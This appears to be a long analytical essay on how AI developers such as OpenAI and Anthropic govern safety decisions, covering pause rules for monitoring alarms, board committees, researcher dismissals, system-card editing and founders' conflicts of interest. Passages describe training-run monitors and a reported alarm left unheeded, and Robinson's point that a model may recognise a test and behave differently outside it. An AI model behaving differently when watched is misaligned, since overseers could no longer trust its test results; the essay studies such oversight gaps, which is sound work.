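An employee who thinks OpenAI has broken its framework can complain under the company's policy for raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate such complaints. A tester who believes that management followed the framework but took a foolish risk has a less obvious route, although she could describe her concern as a problem with how OpenAI is applying the framework.

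Since August, some OpenAI staff have also had a more immediate way to stop a model. The company monitors its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

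This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which NASA's managers didn't do during Columbia's last flight. The rule is also expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. Its weakness is that the research team helps decide whether an alarm is false, and OpenAI doesn't say in its description who prevails if the teams disagree.

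OpenAI's written rules don't fully reflect its staff changes. OpenAI lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it named nobody in that post in its August statement about the team. A vacancy wouldn't block changes, because the head of safety systems, the advisory group and several executives can also propose them. Important changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company, which oversees these risks for the European Union.

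Outsiders can read the advisory group's powers in detail, but it is harder to find out who its current members are. Sandhini Agarwal was its chair in April 2025, when Obsolete reported that the new framework didn't identify the members. She left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Terms last one year, so she may have handed over the chair before then.

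### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and that Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

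The committee gained authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2024 announcement doesn't make clear who decides when a concern has been dealt with. If the committee decides, it can in effect stop a release for good, but its power is much weaker if management decides.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, just after Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation confirmed that Kolter was still chair but didn't list the rest of the committee, so the 2024 list may be out of date.

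Christiano is unlikely to assume that a model is safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

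His appointment gives the committee more technical knowledge, which should make it harder for management to mislead the committee by accident or on purpose. It doesn't by itself give the committee its own testers. Christiano and Kolter can ask better questions about a test result, but they still depend on staff to run the test and report the result.

The committee has some independence because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models. Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. However, the Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. A successful launch could give the Foundation more money to spend, even if the committee's members gain nothing personally.

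Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The Foundation said that as an adviser he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. Otherwise, he could have helped the government evaluate a model whose release he had overseen, or a competitor's model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have also separated testing from the final decision to some extent. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level. The framework named Google's Trust and Compliance Council as one of the bodies to review plans for dealing with such models. This could move part of the decision outside DeepMind, although everyone involved would still work for Google.

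Meta's framework from the same month let research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields when needed. A leadership team then approved the model or asked for more tests or safeguards. This gave the builders a larger formal role in the review than at Google DeepMind. Neither company's procedure described a way for a tester who disagreed to appeal.

In early 2025, a draft from xAI proposed naming an owner for each major risk. This makes it clear whom to blame, but an owner without the power to delay a launch may be blamed for someone else's decision. In METR's comparison, xAI's framework was one of the two without an accountability plan. All three companies may have changed their procedures since.

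### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

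The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied that they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. The letter says the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

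Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. The letter says she later asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

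OpenAI hasn't published enough evidence for an outsider to judge who is right. A developer has good reasons to protect confidential information, and being a safety researcher doesn't excuse someone who mishandles it. But the dismissals could discourage other checkers even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them, including some the company wanted her to have.

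The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That hadn't happened by November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* included METR among four organisations. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would also help OpenAI enforce its confidentiality policies fairly.

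The three also wrote in their letter that they had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but that OpenAI never put the allegation to them, so they couldn't answer it. Before dismissing a safety researcher, a developer could show her the allegations and let her answer them to a board member outside her reporting line. The company could still dismiss someone who had broken the rules, but her manager would have to justify the decision to someone who had heard both accounts.

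## Who writes the safety documents

People outside an AI developer usually learn about its test results from a system card or risk report. By the time a result appears there, several people have selected, worded, shortened or approved it. Any of them can make the document less informative without writing anything false.

### From a test result to a published sentence

Suppose Ravi tests Dana's weapons filter with 400 dangerous requests in English and 100 in Hindi, and three more people then handle his results in turn.

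| Stage | Text | What readers can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ravi's results | The filter blocked 392 of 400 requests in English and 78 of 100 in Hindi | |
| Draft | The filter blocked 94% of 500 dangerous requests | More than a fifth of the Hindi requests got through |
| Edited version | The filter blocked the great majority of dangerous requests | The overall failure rate |
| Redacted version | The filter performed well in internal testing | What Ravi tested |

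Each person could defend their change. One figure is easier to read than two, and a list of the requests that got through might help an attacker.

The problem can also start with the test. If a model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, while a tester who allows ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It had noted these limits in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

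Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It said the delay had made the tests better, and it extended the time allowed between evaluations from three months to six. A deadline puts little pressure on a company that can extend it after missing it, even if the company has a good reason, such as avoiding rushed tests.

Wording can soften during editing. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Research Communications Manager, Safety* describes someone who shapes public "narratives" about the company's safety research, including its evaluations. The manager should explain the work without oversimplifying it, overstating its impact or "creating unnecessary alarm", and should spot risks to the company's reputation early. Avoiding unnecessary alarm is reasonable, but a person responsible for the company's reputation will find it hard to judge neutrally which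 alarm is necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what the company thought appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Redaction is harder for readers to assess because they can't see what was removed. A statement about whether the missing text matters partly solves this. METR opens its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about what was important.

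The executive who signs a document usually can't recheck it. Suppose a system card contains 60 figures and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, perhaps because somebody copied it from an old spreadsheet or changed a filter after it was tested. The chance of at least one wrong figure is then 70%. If a second person compares every figure with the raw results and catches nine errors in ten, the chance falls to 11%. At 15 minutes a figure, this takes 15 hours, which is little work for a large company, though it tends to fall in the week before a launch.

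A sentence can also be accurate when Ravi checks it and become wrong later. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter that screens for dangerous content. It had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise a more favourable assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's policy now commits the company either to keep its safeguards as a risk report describes them or to track and report noteworthy changes. That only works if somebody regularly compares the published description with the safeguards, and people who have just finished a long report may be reluctant to reread it.

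### Builders, checkers or a separate writing team

If Dana writes the document herself, nobody has to explain the model to her. She knows that a colleague put half of the medical texts back into the training data, and she may mention it without anyone asking. She can also start writing months before the launch. But her bonus depends on that launch, and she is proud of the product. Even an honest builder will tend to treat a weakness she plans to fix next week as already fixed.

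Ravi knows better than Dana what the tests covered and how far to trust them. But if he writes the document, he is reporting on his own tests, which creates two problems that separating his role from Dana's doesn't solve. If he never thought to test in Hindi, he would write that the filter blocked 98% of dangerous requests and not mention the gap, because he wouldn't know about it. He also has a reputation for thoroughness to protect, which gives him a reason to leave out the test that broke halfway through.

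A separate writer doesn't have to defend the model or the tests. They might ask why the new draft of a system card gives results for one language when the previous card gave results for five. They also read the text more as an outsider would, so they are more likely to catch a term that engineers and the public understand differently.

However, Lena gets all her facts from Dana and Ravi. If neither tells her about the Hindi results, careful editing won't reveal them, and a clear, confident style may make an incomplete account more convincing. Her independence therefore depends a good deal on access to the raw test records, which would let her check what Ravi tells her. If she has only his summary, she is as dependent on him as NASA's safety staff were on the shuttle engineers.

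If the company can launch the model without its system card, Lena's refusal to publish a sentence delays only the document, and the product team may even prefer the delay. If the launch has to wait for the card, people will answer her questions quickly but also press her to finish.

A developer could make Lena responsible for the text and have Ravi confirm that each sentence matches his results and say what he didn't test. Dana could correct factual mistakes but not remove a finding. If the company kept every draft, anyone could later find out who removed the Hindi figure and ask them why. None of this would help with a danger that all three had failed to think of.

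### OpenAI's transparency team and David Robinson

A group in OpenAI's Safety Systems department, which also handles evaluations and safeguards, does something like Lena's job. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, another job advertisement, describes an editor responsible for the narrative of system cards from the start of work to publication. The editor decides which details and caveats matter and where a claim needs more evidence. She works with evaluators, outside attackers hired to test the models, policy experts, lawyers, and the product marketing and communications teams. OpenAI expects her to use AI heavily, including for drafting.

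The role gives the editor considerable say over the wording, but the advertisement mentions no power to order a test or delay a launch. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes another post in the same department, whose holder gathers some of the safety information for launch decisions by running the safety review and collecting input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff.

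OpenAI lists the editor's job under "Marketing" on its careers page. This may just be a convenient label, since the advertised role is in Safety Systems and calls for intellectual honesty and attention to uncertainty. The pay is a more substantial concern, because OpenAI offers equity and performance-related bonuses on top of a salary of $220,000 to $245,000. A successful launch could raise the value of the editor's equity, and an alarming system card could reduce it. Many of her colleagues also hold equity, so she is no more or less independent than they are.

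David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at the company. On 10 September 2026, he was publicly recruiting for the editor's job. By 3 October, he had resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why.

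Robinson also led the drafting of the current version of the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* by the Chinese outlet 新智元, which reproduced parts of the essay. He therefore helped decide which dangers OpenAI would measure, then oversaw the reports that applied those categories to its models. He would have known what each rule meant, which should have made the reports more consistent. But if the framework had overlooked a danger in a model, reporting it would have meant criticising his own work. This is self-review, even though he didn't build the models or, in this role, run the tests. A developer could avoid it by having someone who didn't draft the framework check each report for dangers the framework doesn't cover.

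His essay was mainly about how OpenAI works. He argued that the company had done well through trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he didn't think new laws and regulations would be enough.

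The press accounts don't report any accusation that OpenAI falsified its safety reports, but one of Robinson's criticisms affects how far readers can rely on them. According to 新智元, he wrote that the company can't be sure a model with good safety scores will behave well in practice, because a model may recognise a test and act differently outside it. A system card could then report every result correctly and still mislead a reader who took the results as a prediction of the model's behaviour in practice. Editing can't fix this, but an editor can put a warning about it next to the score.

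新智元 also relays a claim that, after OpenAI had tightened its controls in response to the Hugging Face break-in, its monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run, but the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The account doesn't establish whether OpenAI's 30-minute rule for such alarms was already in force, so it doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule. But it shows why readers might want evidence of how often a procedure works, as well as a description of it.

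An OpenAI spokesperson replied in comments to Bloomberg, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are a fair response to Robinson's complaint about care, but he had also complained about the pace of launches.

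Former colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give the essay. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI that summer, called Robinson sober and free of ideology, and agreed that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thought the comparison with aviation was harder to apply, since that industry had learned slowly from painful accidents and there isn't time to learn that way with AI. The pseudonymous commentator roon defended iterative deployment as a great success.

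### How Anthropic drafts and redacts its risk reports

At Anthropic, the experts who assess the risks also draft the risk report. Anthropic tries to make up for this through two measures in its policy. First, colleagues who comment on the draft look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and the executives who approve the report see these comments. Second, Anthropic tells the drafters to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models would pose much of that risk anyway. Without this instruction, a drafter could make a large risk look small by describing only Anthropic's contribution to it.

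The policy lists legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy as the main reasons for redacting a report. The list isn't exhaustive, and "intellectual property" could cover nearly anything about how a model works. Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it, but the policy doesn't name a person or team to decide on individual redactions. Staff who see the unredacted report can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

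Outside review is compulsory only when a report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions and it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The people who judge how much AI is speeding up research therefore help decide whether an outsider has to check that judgement. If they underestimate the speed-up, they remove a safeguard that might have caught the mistake.

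Anthropic has sought outside reviews. In March 2026, it shared an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research. It published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Publishing both is useful because readers can see what Anthropic wrote before an outsider objected, whereas the second version alone would have made Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was.

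METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked an important possibility, that AI could accelerate research enough to be dangerous before it could do all of the research itself. It also questioned Anthropic's use of survey answers, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys.

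Anthropic addressed acceleration in its next 186-page report, published on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into its products and systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

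In November, METR concluded in its review of the August report that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR, which by then had access to internal data, also published a separate assessment of the company's progress in October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent the public from checking the disagreement where checking would help most.

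The two estimates measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would have gone without AI, while METR compared recent models' progress with that of an earlier period. METR's estimate was also for October, and the pace may have increased since August. Anthropic's threshold uses a third measure, the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The company clarified this in April 2026, after readers noticed that its earlier wording could also refer to researchers' productivity. Under the policy's definition, if progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the rate would mean multiplying it by about 81 (9 × 9) in that time.

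A drafter can therefore choose a measure that has not yet doubled, either to reassure readers or by accident. The risk report would be easier to check if every edition gave all three measures and defined them the same way.

METR's criticism doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. People inside a fast-changing company may underestimate the pace of change, especially when their tests no longer distinguish between models. Some readers also thought the August report unusually frank. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic had disclosed a good deal it didn't have to, including mistakes, and came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, assuming it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders mostly can't test that assumption. GovAI makes a similar point in its analysis of the policy, where it welcomes the risk reports but notes that they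 still rely largely on self-reporting.

### When a model has no safety document

Someone has to decide that a model needs a system card before anyone writes one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get a separate card because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable.

This was a defensible way to save effort. A company that releases many small updates can't write a hundred pages about each, and a model no more capable than its predecessors may pose no new dangers. But GPT-4.1 was a new model, and software developers building it into their products might have wanted to know how often it followed harmful instructions, which matters for ordinary models as well as the most powerful ones.

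The decision also lets the builder bypass the documentation owner. Lena can insist on the Hindi figure if she is writing a card, but she has no say if Dana's manager has classified the model as a minor update that doesn't need one. Car makers deal with the same temptation by requiring their most independent reviewers to check how engineers graded each hazard. An AI developer could have someone outside the product team approve each decision not to publish a card, and could publish a short explanation of the decision. A paragraph with the main test results would be much less work than a full card and more useful than publishing nothing.

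### Measuring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on whether they publish facts about how they build their models, how the models behave, and how people use them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about what happened after release.

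The fall partly reflects changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so a company could have lost points without becoming more secretive. The ranking is also a poor guide to danger. IBM's models are not among the most capable, and the developers of several of the most capable models scored in the middle.

A high score doesn't mean that what a company published was true, either. The researchers could check whether a developer had described its safety tests, but they couldn't rerun the tests to verify the description. Suppose Ravi's company publishes the 94% figure and a competitor publishes nothing. Ravi's company deserves more credit for disclosure, but the index can't show that the figure leaves out a problem in Hindi.

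The older study *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed a much larger and more varied set of documents, 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Model cards are short descriptions that developers attach to models. Developers completed the section on training most often and were much less likely to fill in those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Most of the cards came from individuals and small groups, and the study predates today's long system cards, so it can't be used to judge OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, one would expect this pattern when builders write their own documents, because they know how they trained the model and have less reason to write about what it does badly.

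The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models with sparse cards or none, and downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that documentation can help a developer attract users. However, a card may attract users because it explains how to run the model, so the result doesn't show that anyone is rewarded for describing weaknesses.

### Lawsuits over safety claims

On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections"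 and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

The allegations concern how OpenAI presented a consumer product, which is broader than what it wrote in its system cards. But system cards also contain statements about a product's safety, and anyone suing the company can quote them. Consumer-protection laws in many states prohibit misleading statements that could affect a customer's decision, often without requiring proof that the company meant to deceive. A sentence softened to avoid alarm could therefore become evidence in court.

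Whether this makes companies more accurate depends on their other options. Suppose a developer can make a strong claim about its weapons filter, publish Ravi's results in full, or publish nothing. The effects, in any unit of money, might be as follows.

| Statement | Gain in sales | Expected legal cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter reliably blocks dangerous requests | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| The filter blocked 98% of English requests and 78% of Hindi requests | 1 | 2 | −1 |
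| No statement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without any legal risk, the company would make the strong claim. The risk of a lawsuit deters that claim, but it also makes silence the company's best option, because even accurate results carry some risk. Somebody could argue, for example, that Ravi's 500 requests weren't representative. If a law or a large customer imposed a penalty of 3 for silence, publishing the results would become the best option. Lawsuits over false claims are therefore more likely to produce accuracy where companies also have a duty to publish, as some do under newer AI laws.

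A company might also try to satisfy a duty to publish with vague language. Courts often treat general boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on, so "we take safety seriously" is legally safer to print than a percentage. A lawyer editing the system card may therefore replace Ravi's figures with a phrase like this. A marketing manager might make the same change for the opposite reason, and readers would lose the same information.

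Drafts create a further risk. If the company's files show that Ravi reported the Hindi figure and that somebody deleted it, a court may find it harder to believe that the omission was innocent. A careful company would leave the figure in, but a less careful one might ask Ravi to report his results by phone. Whoever tests the next version of the filter would then have no record that it had failed in Hindi.

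## Founders who hold several roles

An AI developer can assign engineering, safety testing and documentation to different people who all work under one founder. She may have designed the first model, hired the head of safety and approved the latest system card. Other managers sometimes combine these roles too, but a founder usually also owns part of the company, and perhaps nobody inside it can overrule her.

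### Four conflicts of interest

A founder's shares gain value when a launch succeeds, but this distorts her judgement less than a bonus distorts a builder's, at least where the company's interests are concerned. In the launch example, the company stood to gain 50 or lose 1,000. A founder who owns 40% of it would gain 20 or lose 400, so she breaks even at a 5% chance of a fault, as the company does.

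The founder's shares don't make her account for harm to others. If the fault also does 4,000 of damage outside the company, launching breaks even for society at a 1% chance of a fault, but she would still launch at 4%. The gap is wider at a young company, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth only 200, they break even at a 25% chance of a fault. A founder whose money will run out in June unless she launches in March has even less to lose.

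Founders also review their own work on a larger scale than engineers do. When a founder asks whether a model is safe enough to release, the answer may depend on whether she chose the right research strategy, hired the right people and put the right dangers in the safety framework. An employee who joined last year can call the strategy a mistake more easily than a founder who has defended it to investors for five years.

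The founder also has power over the checker's career. Suppose Ravi joins a start-up on a common type of contract that gives him no shares until he has worked there for a year. In his eleventh month, he finds a fault that would delay the launch. The founder can dismiss him before he owns any shares, and she writes the reference that his next employer will read. He may think of this even if she never threatens him.

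Finally, an employee who disagrees with a founder may have no one independent to appeal to. Ravi can take a disagreement with the head of product to the chief executive, but if the founder is the chief executive, he has to go to a board that she may chair and whose members she may have picked. Even a board with clear legal authority can struggle to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff may have been right to prefer him to the directors, but a tester at OpenAI who disagreed with Altman the following month would have known that most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

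### Why sincere founders are still conflicted

A founder can care a great deal about safety and still have a conflict of interest, because the conflict comes from their position. Anthropic's seven founders are a good example because each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares and that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so each founder must own roughly 1.4%.

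*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, each founder's holding was worth about $21 billion, or about $4 billion after the pledge. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost a founder about $40 million of the part they keep.

The pledge weakens the personal motive, because a founder's life would not change much if she had $3.96 billion instead of $4 billion. But she also wants the $17 billion she means to give away to keep its value, and she may feel better about protecting money for a good cause than about protecting her own.

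A founder can also come to see the company's success as a safety measure. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI largely accepts this reasoning. It may well be correct, but it supports almost any launch by a company that considers itself careful, since each launch helps the company keep up. A founder who believes it will rarely feel a conflict between safety and sales, so she gets no warning that her judgement needs checking. She could ask whether she would accept the same argument from a competitor.

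Owning no shares doesn't remove a founder's conflict of interest. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but his reputation and influence depended heavily on its products.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gave the job of running its safety policy to two of its founders in turn. Sam McCandlish was the first Responsible Scaling Officer, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024, when McCandlish was chief technology officer and Kaplan was chief science officer. Schuett's version of the three lines model puts both executive posts at the top of the first line, with the builders. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, such as interpreting the rules and challenging a release, look more like second-line work, so each man was in effect responsible for challenging his own decisions.

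According to Anthropic, the July 2026 version of the policy was still current on 2 December. It describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" without giving a name. A founder may therefore hold the post but doesn't have to, and readers can't tell from this description whether the officer still runs research. One added line with the officer's name and other job title would make this clear.

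The officer has six listed duties, and Anthropic provides a counterweight to some of them.

| What the officer does | Who else has a say |
|---|---|
| Approves training and release decisions based on risk assessments | The chief executive, who decides jointly on each risk report |
| Proposes changes to the policy | The chief executive, who proposes them too, and the board, which approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
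| Receives reports of possible breaches | At least one executive outside the officer's reporting line; the board gets a summary every quarter |
| Interprets the policy in unclear cases | Nobody in advance, though an outside firm reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year |
| Reviews major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy models | Nobody specified |
| Makes sure that safety work has enough resources | Nobody specified |

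The duty over resources is awkward for anyone who also runs research. Suppose the safety testers and the team training the next model both want the same 1,000 chips in the month before a launch. An officer with no other job can argue the testers' case to the chief science officer. If one person holds both posts, he weighs the two requests alone, and the testers may never learn why they didn't get the chips.

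Interpretation may matter more than approval, because the policy's thresholds leave much to judgement. For example, the officer may have to say whether it is "plausible" that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains most of a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Under older versions of the policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic itself argued that this gave the company an incentive not to make such findings. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the implied promise to pause. This took some pressure off the officer, who can now report a high risk without stopping the company's work, but the report may also have less effect on what the company does.

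In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might breach the policy. An employee who doubts the officer's reading of a rule no longer has to begin with a formal complaint. This helps resolve honest confusion, but it is less useful to someone who thinks the officer is knowingly bending the rule.

### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

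The board and the Trust are above the officer and the chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which would be at least four on a board of seven. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so they would not share the founders' conflict of interest from owning equity.

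The Trust and the board could restrain a founder who served as Responsible Scaling Officer. The board could refuse a change to the policy. The officer can't avoid a compulsory outside review by calling a report's redactions minor, because the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that they are significant. Even if none of them does, the Trust can request a review. If these checks failed, the Trust could replace the directors it had elected with people willing to replace the executives.

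Most of these powers work slowly. The board and the Trust usually hear of a decision afterwards, and replacing directors over a single launch would be drastic. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. The directors would then see the evidence while they could still act on it.

The trustees would also need help with the evidence. In October, the Trust had four members and an empty fifth seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to head the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. People with this experience should be able to tell when an argument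 is evasive, but they are less likely to notice that a test of deception used the wrong prompts.

The more serious objection is that the board can't act as an independent third line, because the people it oversees have so much influence over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. Anthropic's own rules would treat having a sibling at the company as a conflict of interest for an outside reviewer.

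The founders also hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose. Employees have a separate class of shares that lets them vote on a limited set of questions. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Despite this objection, the Trust isn't powerless, because only the founders and employees together could overrule it, and employees who had read an alarming risk report might refuse. No single founder controls the special share either. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, and that it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. But four of the seven founders can direct the vote, and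 all seven own similar numbers of shares, so if the conflict comes from equity, consulting the other six doesn't reduce it.

Anthropic recommends that developers restrict the ability of every insider, including the chief executive, to get around the rules on using the most capable models. Mowshowitz welcomes this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic addresses the recommendation to the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

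### Altman's seat on the safety committee

Altman was one of four directors on OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and alignment science. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board. Altman ran those processes as chief executive, so he would have helped to judge them on the committee and then voted as a director on whether he should change them.

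There was a practical argument for including the chief executive on the committee. It had to finish in 90 days, so it needed someone who could get answers from every department, and he was more likely to make time for recommendations he had helped to write. But OpenAI could have had most of that benefit by inviting him to meetings as a witness.

Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee when it became independent in September 2024, so he no longer helps review his own decisions. The change did less to limit his power over the careers of the staff who brief the committee, because they still work for a company he runs.

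### Disputed approvals at the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's earlier body for this work was the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran with Microsoft to review models before release. Accounts differ on how faithfully the companies used it, and the evidence is stronger for some episodes than for others.

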